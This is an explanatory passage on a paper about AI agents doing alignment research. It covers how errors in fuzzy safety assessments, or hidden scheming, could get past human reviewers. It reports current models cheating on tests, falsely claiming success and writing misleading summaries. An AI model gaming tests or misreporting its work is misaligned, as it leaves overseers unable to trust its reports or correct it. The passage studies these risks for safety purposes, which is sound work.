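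### Alignment research as the decisive domain

If an edge in one domain could be enough for a catastrophe, that domain is most likely alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers rely on this research to decide which systems they can trust, so an error in it could lead them to remove the other checks themselves.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan for having AI agents do alignment research. Under the plan, developers first confirm that one generation of agents isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents then help study the next generation. The results go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming either. If that probability is high enough,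 the new agents help study the generation after that.

Some of the necessary work is easy to check, such as a proof or the code for an experiment. But a safety assessment also depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, developers have to judge how well a system's honesty in artificial situations predicts its behaviour elsewhere, because they can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the opportunity to cause a disaster.

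Human researchers make errors in such judgements too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those of AI agents to be harder to notice:

- Training rewards agents for research that people approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might give a test of scheming a file name that tells the model under test what it is for.
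- Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of different people.
- Agents produce more research, which puts reviewers under pressure and makes hidden connections between results harder to spot.
- A solution for very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

None of these reasons requires the agents to scheme. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that an assessment could be catastrophically wrong without it.

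An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper would reach a reassuring result 90% of the time if the agent isn't scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to less than 1 in 50,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that each paper would then reach a reassuring result 90% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. The same ten results would then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 1 in 11.

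In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because people may discover that an assessment was wrong only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

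Their scenario doesn't require the system to be more capable than its reviewers, either overall or in one domain, because training can favour whatever convinces them. But a catastrophe would also require the next system to be misaligned and capable enough to do enormous harm. The failure in one domain is dangerous mainly because it allows a system with much broader abilities to be deployed. In the example with five checks, if a false assessment persuaded everyone to be less careful, so that the last four people also approved harmful plans 90% of the time, the system's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 59%.

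The five reasons are mostly arguments, not measurements. Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of current models cheating, but people detected the cheating in these cases. On impossible programming tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes produce misleading work when they can't succeed, but not how often misleading alignment research would get past careful reviewers or whether human researchers would do better.

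One could also reply that developers get some feedback before anything terrible happens. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, noticed the misleading summaries from Claude models simply by using them. If capabilities grow in small steps, each generation could reveal mistakes in the assessment of the last. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that methods tested on weaker systems will keep working on systems more capable than people. Feedback is therefore most likely to help over the next few steps, and least likely to help with a system that could hide its misbehaviour or stop people from correcting it.

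Another reply is that agents could learn to do this research well from tasks that people can check. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that it may learn only what the existing tests measure. To find out whether it had also learned to design good tests, people would have to judge the new tests, which they were already bad at.

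Developers could also use debate or a similar method to break a safety assessment into smaller questions. This helps if people judge the smaller questions better than the whole, but some would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. The answers would also be probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. Reviewers could simplify this by reading only the most important papers, but they would then have to trust an agent to choose them.

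Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the problem on work that only specialists can judge. Researchers could give non-specialists different kinds of help and compare their verdicts with the specialists'. In another proposed experiment, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. Developers could use the results to measure how often reviewers wrongly approve work and whether different review methods miss the same errors.
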